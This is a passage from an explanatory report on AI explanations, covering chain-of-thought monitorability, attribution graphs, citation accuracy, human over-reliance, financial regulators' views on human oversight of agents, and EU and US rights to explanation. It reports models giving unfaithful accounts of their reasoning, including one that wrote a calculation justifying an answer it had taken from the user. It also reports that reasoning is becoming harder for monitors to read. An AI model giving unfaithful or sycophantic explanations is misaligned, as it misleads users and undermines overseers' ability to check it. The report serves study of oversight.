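Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is a central goal of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Wang, Low and colleagues found that it accompanies better unwritten reasoning. Some changes to a network's design also improve unwritten reasoning. Later training by trial and error, and training on text that other models wrote, can increase control over the reasoning. The researchers call both signs imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

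If they are right, the problem is a side effect of ordinary progress and can get worse without any company making a mistake. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the LessWrong author draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and wants all leading developers to publish their figures, as OpenAI has done.

OpenAI's Astra model may be an example of how a model's design affects what its reasoning reveals. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which the network runs its internal state through some of the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more computation before it writes the next word. OpenAI acknowledges in documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than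 that of earlier models.

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, has found a similar trend across frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### Attribution graphs and a sum

Another approach is to trace the model's internal steps instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku using *attribution graphs*. The researchers train a second network to imitate parts of the model using *features*, units that each respond to something a person can often name, such as a number ending in 6. For a single prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output. They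 then remove weak connections and group features with similar roles, which leaves a diagram of intermediate steps.

The diagram describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a feature in the original and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph contained two parallel paths. One estimated the result at roughly 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

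The model's answer was right, and its explanation described a valid method, but not the one it had used. Anthropic believes the model learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, but had to develop its own way of doing them. Nothing in the training required the two to match. This is worrying for models' explanations in general, because a user would have had no reason to doubt this one.

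Attribution graphs can also show that a chain of thought is false. In another example, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round the result down, a calculation it couldn't do internally. The user said they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4, but the graph showed that it had chosen 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer. This example resembles the hint test, except that the researchers could see how the hint had entered the reasoning.

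Such tools cover a small part of what models do. Anthropic's researchers judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose those prompts themselves, so the figure does not mean that the graphs explain a quarter of the model's behaviour. Anthropic also cautioned that the method captured only a fraction of the computation even for short, simple prompts. A person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a few dozen words, and a customer assistant's conversation may run to thousands.

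No regulator or outside auditor is publicly known to rely on attribution graphs to judge a deployed system. An auditor would need the model's weights, which even most deployers lack. US guidance on banks' models also excludes generative AI. Anthropic has released software that draws the graphs for some models with public weights, so a bank that runs one of those models could experiment with them.

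Automation may reduce the labour. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) translates the activity in a model's layers into words at each step of its written reasoning. A classifier then uses patterns in these translations to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. But the translation is a post hoc explanation, so someone also has to establish that it is faithful.

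### Do cited sources support the text?

Readers can check citations without access to the model, which is an advantage over the other explanations. Evaluators usually measure the share of statements that their citations fully support, and the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. An answer with ten statements and only one citation, which fully supports its statement, scores 10% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

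In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check whether the citations given by four search assistants, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, supported their answers. Citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of the sentences, and 74.5 per cent of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations, so readers could not rely on their impression of an answer to judge how well its citations supported it.

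The problem persisted in later measurements. Kevin Wu and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2025) examined answers to medical questions. When GPT-4o could search the web, its sources failed to support about 30 per cent of individual statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. These figures imply that the failures cluster, because if each statement failed independently, only 17 per cent of answers with five statements would be fully supported. A reader who finds one bad citation therefore has good reason to suspect the others in the same answer.

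In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger study, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent of the answers. The 31 per cent includes missing and misleading attributions as well as wrong ones, so it can't be compared directly with the medical figure. Providers have since replaced the models in all three studies, and current rates may well be lower.

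A citation can also support a statement without explaining why the model made it. The model may have produced the statement from what it learned in training and then attached a page that happened to agree. The reader can still use the citation to check the statement, but if the page were later corrected, the model might go on making the same statement.

Researchers can test whether a source influenced a model's answer by removing the source and checking how the model's output changes. ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2024, applies the idea behind LIME to the supplied sources. It deletes random parts of them and measures how likely the model is to write the same statement without those parts. Attribution works here because it explains one statement at a time. A deployer that controls the documents its assistant reads could run this check on a sample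 of answers, but a customer who sees only the finished text could not.

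## Do explanations help people tell when an AI system is wrong?

A loan officer who sees a score and an explanation still has to decide whether to act on the score. Ideally, the officer accepts it when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong, which researchers call *appropriate reliance*. Accepting a wrong output is *over-reliance*, and rejecting a right one is *under-reliance*. An explanation can reduce one of these errors while increasing the other, and average accuracy won't show this.

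In an invented example, an AI system answers 100 cases and gets 80 right. A person accepts or rejects each answer, and when they reject one, their own answer is right half the time. Without explanations, the person accepts 85 per cent of the system's right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. With explanations, those figures rise to 95 and 80 per cent.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
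|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct decisions after a rejection | 11 | 4 |
| Correct decisions in total | 79 | 80 |

With explanations, the person lets through 16 of the system's errors instead of 10 and is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A study that measured only accuracy would miss this and find that explanations helped slightly. The gain in accuracy comes entirely from agreeing more often with a system that is usually right. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would also get 80.

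### Experiments with language models

The most recent experiments, which involve language models, suggest that people value the evidence behind an answer more than an explanation of it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers used an AI fact-checker. Each worker saw eight claims, each with the system's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could click to open. One group also read explanations of the verdicts, another read explanations of why the system was certain or uncertain, and the rest got no explanation.

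Participants in every group overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the system was right. Those who had explanations used the documents less, but turned to them when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more, while those who trusted it less relied on the documents. The people most at risk of relying too much on the system may therefore be the least likely to check it against the documents.

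The explanations people find useful aren't necessarily the ones that help them catch errors. In early trials without a time limit, participants often read the documents and judged the claim for themselves, so the researchers changed the task to make people pay attention to the AI. The final version gave participants five minutes per claim and asked them to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. The fact-checker ran on Qwen2.5-14B, a small model much less capable than current ones. A newer model would probably write more convincing explanations, and people might then open the documents less often.

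*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and separated three things that such experiments tend to merge: whether people suspect an answer, whether they check it, and whether it affects their decision. Most studies measured only the last. The more reliable improvements came from features that made answers easier to check, such as cited sources. General warnings did little; for example, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Satisfaction was also a poor guide to accuracy, since people who chose cars with an AI search tool enjoyed the experience more even when their decisions were less accurate.

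The clearest figures come from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no style questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. (ChatGPT and Perplexity had written the material in 2024. The explanations argued for the answer and did not describe how a model had reached it.) The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI:

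| What came with the answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI system's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires.

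Without sources, participants agreed with the AI more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The choice of questions probably explains this. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the AI's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed. This makes the experiment a hard test, and over-reliance may be lower on questions where people's own guesses are better.

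Which design is best also depends on how often the AI is right. With half the answers wrong, participants were correct 52.6 per cent of the time with sources alone and 47.7 per cent with explanations alone. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time, explanations alone would give 72 per cent and sources alone 69. The order switches at an AI accuracy of about 75 per cent. A company that tests a very accurate assistant could therefore find that explanations improve results, even though they make its users accept more of the remaining errors. (Users who simply copied that assistant would be right 90 per cent of the time.)

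Participants opened a source in only 22 to 28 per cent of the cases where sources were provided, so reading the sources can't account for all of their effect. Some explanations were also inconsistent. One stated that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64 per cent for skin and 83 per cent for lungs. Participants relied less on wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, but there were only three such answers. If newer models produce inconsistent explanations less often, readers will have fewer of these clues that an answer is wrong.

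### Experiments with scoring models

An explanation can describe a model exactly and still fail to help people notice its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, tested this with models that predict the prices of New York apartments. The final version of the paper, from 2021, reports experiments with 3,800 participants. The researchers varied whether the model used two inputs or eight, and whether people could see its weights or only its prediction, but kept the predictions the same.

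People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than other participants did, and people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its large mistakes. For example, the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high. The researchers suspect information overload, since people studying the weights may not notice that the apartment is odd. Rudin recommends this kind of readable model for important decisions. A readable model may still help its developers find errors, but this experiment gives good reason not to assume it will help a busy loan officer.

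In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked for cases in which a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. They noted that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI was more accurate than both the person and the pair, so people could improve simply by agreeing with it more often. They therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants. These were more than 1,500 online workers, who judged whether reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. The pairs outperformed both the person and the AI alone, but explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

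Experts had similar trouble. In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model and others from one that was deliberately biased, for instance to favour pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For the biased model, these maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning.

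| AI assistance | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible. But even a gain of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss unrecovered.

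These results are consistent with a broader analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), which combined 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. Pairs tended to gain when the person was better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better, probably because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule a machine. This evidence suggests that when people oversee systems that outperform them, many of their decisions to overrule the system will be mistakes.

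### When checking is easier than solving

Explanations help in some tasks. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. They ran five experiments in which 731 people had to find the way out of a maze with a simulated AI's help. The explanation marked the AI's proposed path on the maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance in difficult mazes, where following a marked path is much quicker than finding one and a path that runs through a wall is plainly wrong. They made no difference in easy mazes, because solving these took little more effort than checking the AI's answer. Over-reliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to read and how much money a correct answer earned. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) likewise states that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make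 checking the advice easier, or more worthwhile, than trusting it.

Unlike the marked path, most explanations of a score don't help the user check whether it is right. If the officer reads that two missed payments added 1.6 to an applicant's score, nothing on the screen shows whether 1.6 is too much. To judge that, the officer would have to estimate the risk independently, which is what the model was bought to do. The officer can, however, ask the applicant whether she missed the payments. Feature attributions are therefore more likely to reveal mistakes in the file than mistakes in the model. Similarly, a heat map shows a clinician where to look, but the clinician still has to interpret the X-ray.

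A bank could also tell its officers where the model tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which short descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people notice errors in three kinds of task. If officers were told that the model is often wrong about people who recently became self-employed, they would know to spend an extra ten minutes on those files. A general warning would not help them choose which files to check.

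Another approach is to make people think before they can agree. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 participants, who replaced ingredients in meals to make the meals healthier. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy demanding mental work.

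Deciding first also takes time. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to assess an application unaided and two minutes to review the model's recommendation. Reviewing 40 recommendations takes 80 minutes, while assessing all 40 applications first and then reviewing the recommendations takes eight hours. A bank that bought the model to save time won't accept this for every file, but it could require officers to decide first on a random sample and on the kinds of case where the model is known to be weak.

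### Automation bias in human review

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other information, including one's own judgement, contradicts it. It is a particular problem for human review, because reviewers are there to catch the system's errors.

In a study in *Radiology* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which the researchers had made wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 80 per cent of the mammograms with a correct suggestion, but only 20 per cent of those with a wrong one. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82 to 46 per cent.

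Rare errors are also harder to find. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for a tool. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. A reviewer of a good AI system is also looking for something rare, and probably has a harder task, since a tool is recognisable once someone looks at it, while a wrong refusal may look exactly like a right one. As a system improves, the person checking it gets less practice at finding errors and has less reason to expect any.

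Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. Green also warned that such policies can make faulty systems seem legitimate and shift responsibility from the agencies and companies behind an algorithm to the staff who use it.

A low override rate doesn't show whether review works. If an overseer overrules 1 per cent of decisions, the system may be excellent, or the overseer may be approving everything that doesn't look absurd. A bank can measure over-reliance directly by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many the overseer catches, much as airports test their screeners with images of fake weapons. The test also needs correct decisions that look unusual, because an overseer who rejected everything would catch every error.

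### Why regulators questioned the human in the loop

In finance, doubts became prominent in 2026 about having a human in the loop, who approves each output before it takes effect. The doubts were mostly about AI agents, and the main objection was that people can't keep up with the agents.

At three roundtables in late 2025, banks and insurers described agents as a challenge to the idea of keeping a human in the loop (Bank of England, 2026). Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. In February, members of a consortium of industry and academic experts debated whether a human in the loop is enough. One member thought that errors might become difficult to detect, and that firms might have to monitor the parts of a system in real time instead of its outputs (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). These were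 members' opinions, not the Bank's policy.

Officials soon expressed similar doubts. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, considered it more important to retain overall accountability. In June, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden told a central banking conference that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions "is unlikely to ..." (*Agents of change*, Breeden, 2026).

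The same month, the FSB (2026) published a draft of 12 sound practices for financial firms that use AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes one of the draft's case studies, a bank whose fraud systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day, or over 900 a second. That is far too many for people to review. Instead, an agent proposes new rules for detecting fraud, and staff approve each rule before it takes effect. This works because there are far fewer rules than transactions.

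Many agents don't produce anything so easy to approve. According to the draft, an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them. If an agent takes 300 steps, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. A person who sees only the result may not notice the error, and checking all 300 steps could take as much effort as doing the task.

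For agents, the draft therefore favoured a "human in command", who sets the limits of an agent's autonomy without approving individual decisions. It also expected firms to need AI systems to monitor other AI systems and alert people when something goes wrong. This deals with the volume, but automation bias could return if overseers who depend on alerts take their absence as proof that nothing is wrong. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also miss the same errors.

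The FSB's final guidance in October gave people a larger role again. It called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). It also dropped a recommendation to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

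Triggers for human approval make sense given the experiments, because a person who receives ten requests a day can examine each one more carefully than a person who receives a thousand. But the triggers have to select the cases in which the agent is likely to be wrong. The draft suggested requiring approval for payments above a threshold, which would stop a large payment to the wrong account but not a hundred small ones. Each request must also include something the person can check quickly, such as the supplier's invoice beside the agent's payment details. If it includes only the agent's reasons, which may not be faithful, the person will probably approve more payments, both good and bad.

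## What explanation is owed to a person affected by an automated decision?

A person refused a loan has a stronger motive to look for errors than an overseer with many cases to review, and she knows facts about herself that the bank may have wrong. But she can check only what the bank tells her. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act both entitle people to an explanation in certain cases. In the United States, lenders must give reasons to anyone they refuse, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

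### Scores that count as decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The affected person can then ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can also give their view, contest the decision and have a member of staff intervene.

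In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision under Article 22 when it calculates a score and lenders rely heavily on it. Agencies could previously argue that Article 22 did not concern them, because they only calculated scores and lenders made the decisions. The obligations therefore fall on the agency as well as the lender, as the lawyer Ruth Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The case began when a German bank refused a woman a loan because of a score from the credit agency SCHUFA, as the law firm TLT recounts in *SCHUFA case*. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to find out whether the score had determined this refusal, so an agency's legal position depends partly on how its customers use its scores.

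The loan applicant's bank runs its own model and has an officer make the final decision, so the SCHUFA ruling doesn't fit her case exactly. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) write that a common view before the ruling was that Article 22 did not apply if a person examined each case, even if automation bias led that person to follow the machine. If the bank's officers almost always follow the score, the court's reasoning in SCHUFA probably covers their decisions too.

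### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The SCHUFA ruling left open how much a company has to explain. That question reached the CJEU in the case of an Austrian woman whom the court calls CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from having to tell her more, and lost in October 2019. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the judges found that she could not understand her score from this. Their decision became final, but the agency provided nothing further. CK sued again after the City of Vienna, which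 was responsible for enforcement, declared that the agency had fulfilled its duty.

The Vienna court that heard the new case asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check all this.

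There was good reason to check, because the score the agency had sent CK showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal implied that she could not afford €10 a month.

### What the court required

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The court reasoned largely from the purpose of the right, since people can properly contest an automated decision only if they understand the reasons for it. The explanation must therefore be concise and easy to understand, and it must show which of the person's data the company used.

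The court decided that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because a lay person could not follow either. A company cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse to explain nothing. The court objected to complexity and length, so it might accept a short scorecard of points, but it would not accept a neural network's weights.

For credit profiles, the CJEU suggested that national judges could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, though it did not require this form. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which a bank can give even for a black-box model.

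The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful. The court held that the agency had to explain the difference between CK's good score and the refusal. She noticed a problem only because the two contradicted each other, and most false explanations won't contradict the decision so visibly.

The judgment partly addresses this through its treatment of trade secrets. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow this blanket rule. The company therefore no longer decides whether its own secrecy claim succeeds,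 and an independent body can compare the explanation with the formula even if the applicant never sees the formula.

Suppose that the refusal of the €15,000 loan counts as an automated decision. With the logistic regression described earlier, the bank could write to the applicant:

> Our scoring system estimated a 29 per cent chance that you would not repay this loan. We lend only when the estimate is below 10 per cent. The system used two facts about you: your debts equal half your yearly income, and you missed two payments in the past year. Both raised the estimate. With one missed payment it would have been 15 per cent, and with none, 8 per cent. With two missed payments, we would have approved the loan if your debts had been about 6 per cent of your yearly income. You can tell us your view, contest this decision and ask a member of staff to review it.

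She can also request a copy of the data itself under a separate part of the same GDPR article. If the credit bureau had confused her with someone of the same name, she could probably tell from the copy.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act provides a second right to an explanation, which the European Parliament added late in the negotiations. Wendehorst and Dorffner consider it the only true right of affected people in the Act, which otherwise resembles product safety law.

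Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. These include systems for credit scoring, hiring, university admissions, public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance. Article 86 does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure, and systems that detect financial fraud do not count as credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider those effects harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, according to the text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. So the applicant would write to her bank, even though another firm built the model.

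Other laws can restrict the Article 86 right, which applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An applicant whose refusal counts as an automated decision under the GDPR would therefore generally rely on that law instead. Article 86 matters most when a person really takes part in the decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner think it covers any use of a system that could by its nature substantially influence the result, though they accept that the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for a separate right.

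The right may also have a loophole, because a system on the list does not count as high-risk if, among other things, it does not materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that the right does not apply if the system was exempt from the start, at the provider's level. But a bank that uses a high-risk system cannot avoid explaining a refusal by claiming that it gave the output little weight.

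An explanation under Article 86 has to describe the officer's part as well as the model's:

> A loan officer refused your application after seeing an estimate from a credit-scoring system that we bought from another company. The system put your chance of default at 29 per cent, and our limit is 10 per cent. The officer also read your file and could have approved the loan despite the estimate, but found no reason to do so. The main reasons for the refusal were the two payments you missed in the past year and your debts, which equal half your yearly income.

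This version gives no alternative figures, because Article 86 doesn't mention them. A court might still require them as part of a "meaningful" explanation, as the CJEU's interpretation of the same word in the GDPR suggests.

### When can people use Article 86?

The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, the date artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives for the right to an explanation. An amendment that entered into force a week earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendment did not change its wording or date.

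Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk is in the postponed part of the Act. The amended Article 111(2) makes it hard for an applicant to argue that the list itself is clear enough for her to use the right already. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the postponed rules apply, the Act covers the companies that supply or use it only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. This includes any scoring model in use today.

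On the safest reading, then, nobody can rely on Article 86 against a bank before 2 December 2027. Even then, the right would cover only models that are new to the market or significantly redesigned. According to the amendment's preamble, a provider can keep selling copies of an older system under the same exemption as long as the design stays the same, so a bank could buy an unchanged model in 2029 and owe no explanation under Article 86. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data would count as a significant design change.

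Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the system is. This gives someone refused a public benefit a final date to rely on, which someone refused a private loan does not have. Until Article 86 becomes usable, a person refused by an officer who exercises real judgement may have no European right to an explanation of the score.

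### Reasons for refusal in US lending

American credit law requires the same explanation however automated the decision was. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that a lender that refuses an application must send an *adverse action notice* within 30 days, with either specific reasons or a statement that the applicant may ask for them. Under the section of Regulation B quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, the lender must give the principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

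The official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe the factors it "actually considered or scored". According to the interpretation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The regulation includes sample forms that list common reasons, but ticking the closest one is not enough. In an example reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender that considers only bank references has to write "insufficient bank references" instead of "insufficient credit references".

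This demand for accuracy resembles the CJEU's, but a US notice can contain much less. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable where "too short a period of residence" would be more informative. Apart from standard legal wording, the refused applicant's notice could be this short:

> We cannot approve your application. The principal reasons are the number of payments you missed in the past year and the amount you owe relative to your income.

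She could not learn from this that avoiding one missed payment would have left her estimate at 15 per cent, still too high for the loan. The order of the reasons may not mean much either, because it can change with the reference case the bank uses.

The CFPB issued two circulars on how lenders should write these notices. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered decisions based on complex algorithms, and *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) covered the sample forms. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025) counted at least 33 other guidance documents still in place that June, including a circular on credit card rewards.

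Regulation B itself still applies. The bureau changed it in 2026, but the changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. A bank that uses a neural network must therefore still give specific and accurate reasons, though it no longer has the bureau's guidance on how to do so.

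### Enforcement, and who carries the burden

The European court cases show that people can enforce a right to an explanation, but not how many try. Enforcement can also be slow. More than five years passed between CK's final victory in an Austrian court and the CJEU's ruling, and the Vienna court still had to decide exactly what the agency must tell her.

Article 86 may be harder to enforce. It is not among the obligations in the AI Act whose breach can bring a company a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, as the text in Eduverse shows. Member states can set their own penalties. An affected person can also complain to a market surveillance authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work, and Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt that this counts as a remedy. Many countries were also slow to prepare. When the Future of Privacy Forum's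 *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) appeared, only five member states had notified the European Commission of a contact point whose national designation was final.

In the United States, enforcement is moving away from the federal government. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* predicts more enforcement by states and through private lawsuits, and cites a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender whose AI models could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. That case was about discrimination, so it is only indirect evidence about notices. The NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, argues that lawyers can still use the withdrawn federal guidance in private cases.

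Critics can reasonably object that these rights leave the work to the person with the least time, money and knowledge. Over two years, CK's phone contract would have cost €240, far less than most people would spend on a lawyer. One explanation also can't reveal a pattern across thousands of decisions. Suppose a fault in a data feed causes a bank to wrongly refuse loans to 1,000 people, 5 per cent of them ask why, and one in ten of those recognises the error. Only five people could then challenge it, and the other 995 would go without a loan.

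Defenders of these rights can reply that five challenges may be enough to expose a fault the bank might never have found alone. An applicant knows at once whether she missed two payments, while a validator who studies the whole model may have no reason to doubt her file. A single case can also help other people. The ruling in CK's case applies to companies throughout the EU and removed Austria's general exception for business secrets.

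The reply is convincing when a file contains wrong facts, but much less so when the model is flawed, because an applicant who reads an accurate explanation is no better able than a loan officer to notice the flaw.

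## What do supervisory authorities ask firms to show?

A bank's validators are responsible for finding flaws that an applicant cannot see, and supervisory authorities check how well they do it. For fifteen years the main American standard for this work was SR 11-7, guidance on model risk management that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. Its successor, SR 26-2, keeps the central ideas but puts them much less forcefully. Only a few other national authorities have published comparable guidance, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, and they may not have had advanced AI models in mind when they wrote it.

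### What a validator has to establish

*Conceptual soundness* concerns a model's design. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validators assess and document the modelling choices, assumptions, judgements and data behind a model. For the loan model with the penalty, they would ask why the penalty starts at an income of 35,000, which data the developers based that figure on, and whether a gradual penalty would predict defaults equally well. If a neural network had learned a similar penalty, nobody would know to ask about it.

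*Outcomes analysis* compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Suppose the bank grants 10,000 loans with an average estimated default risk of 5 per cent. About 500 borrowers should default, but 620 do. If defaults were independent, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 45, so either the model underestimates risk or the economy has got worse. The bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, so outcomes analysis can't reveal mistaken refusals unless the bank also lends to a random sample of people the model would reject.

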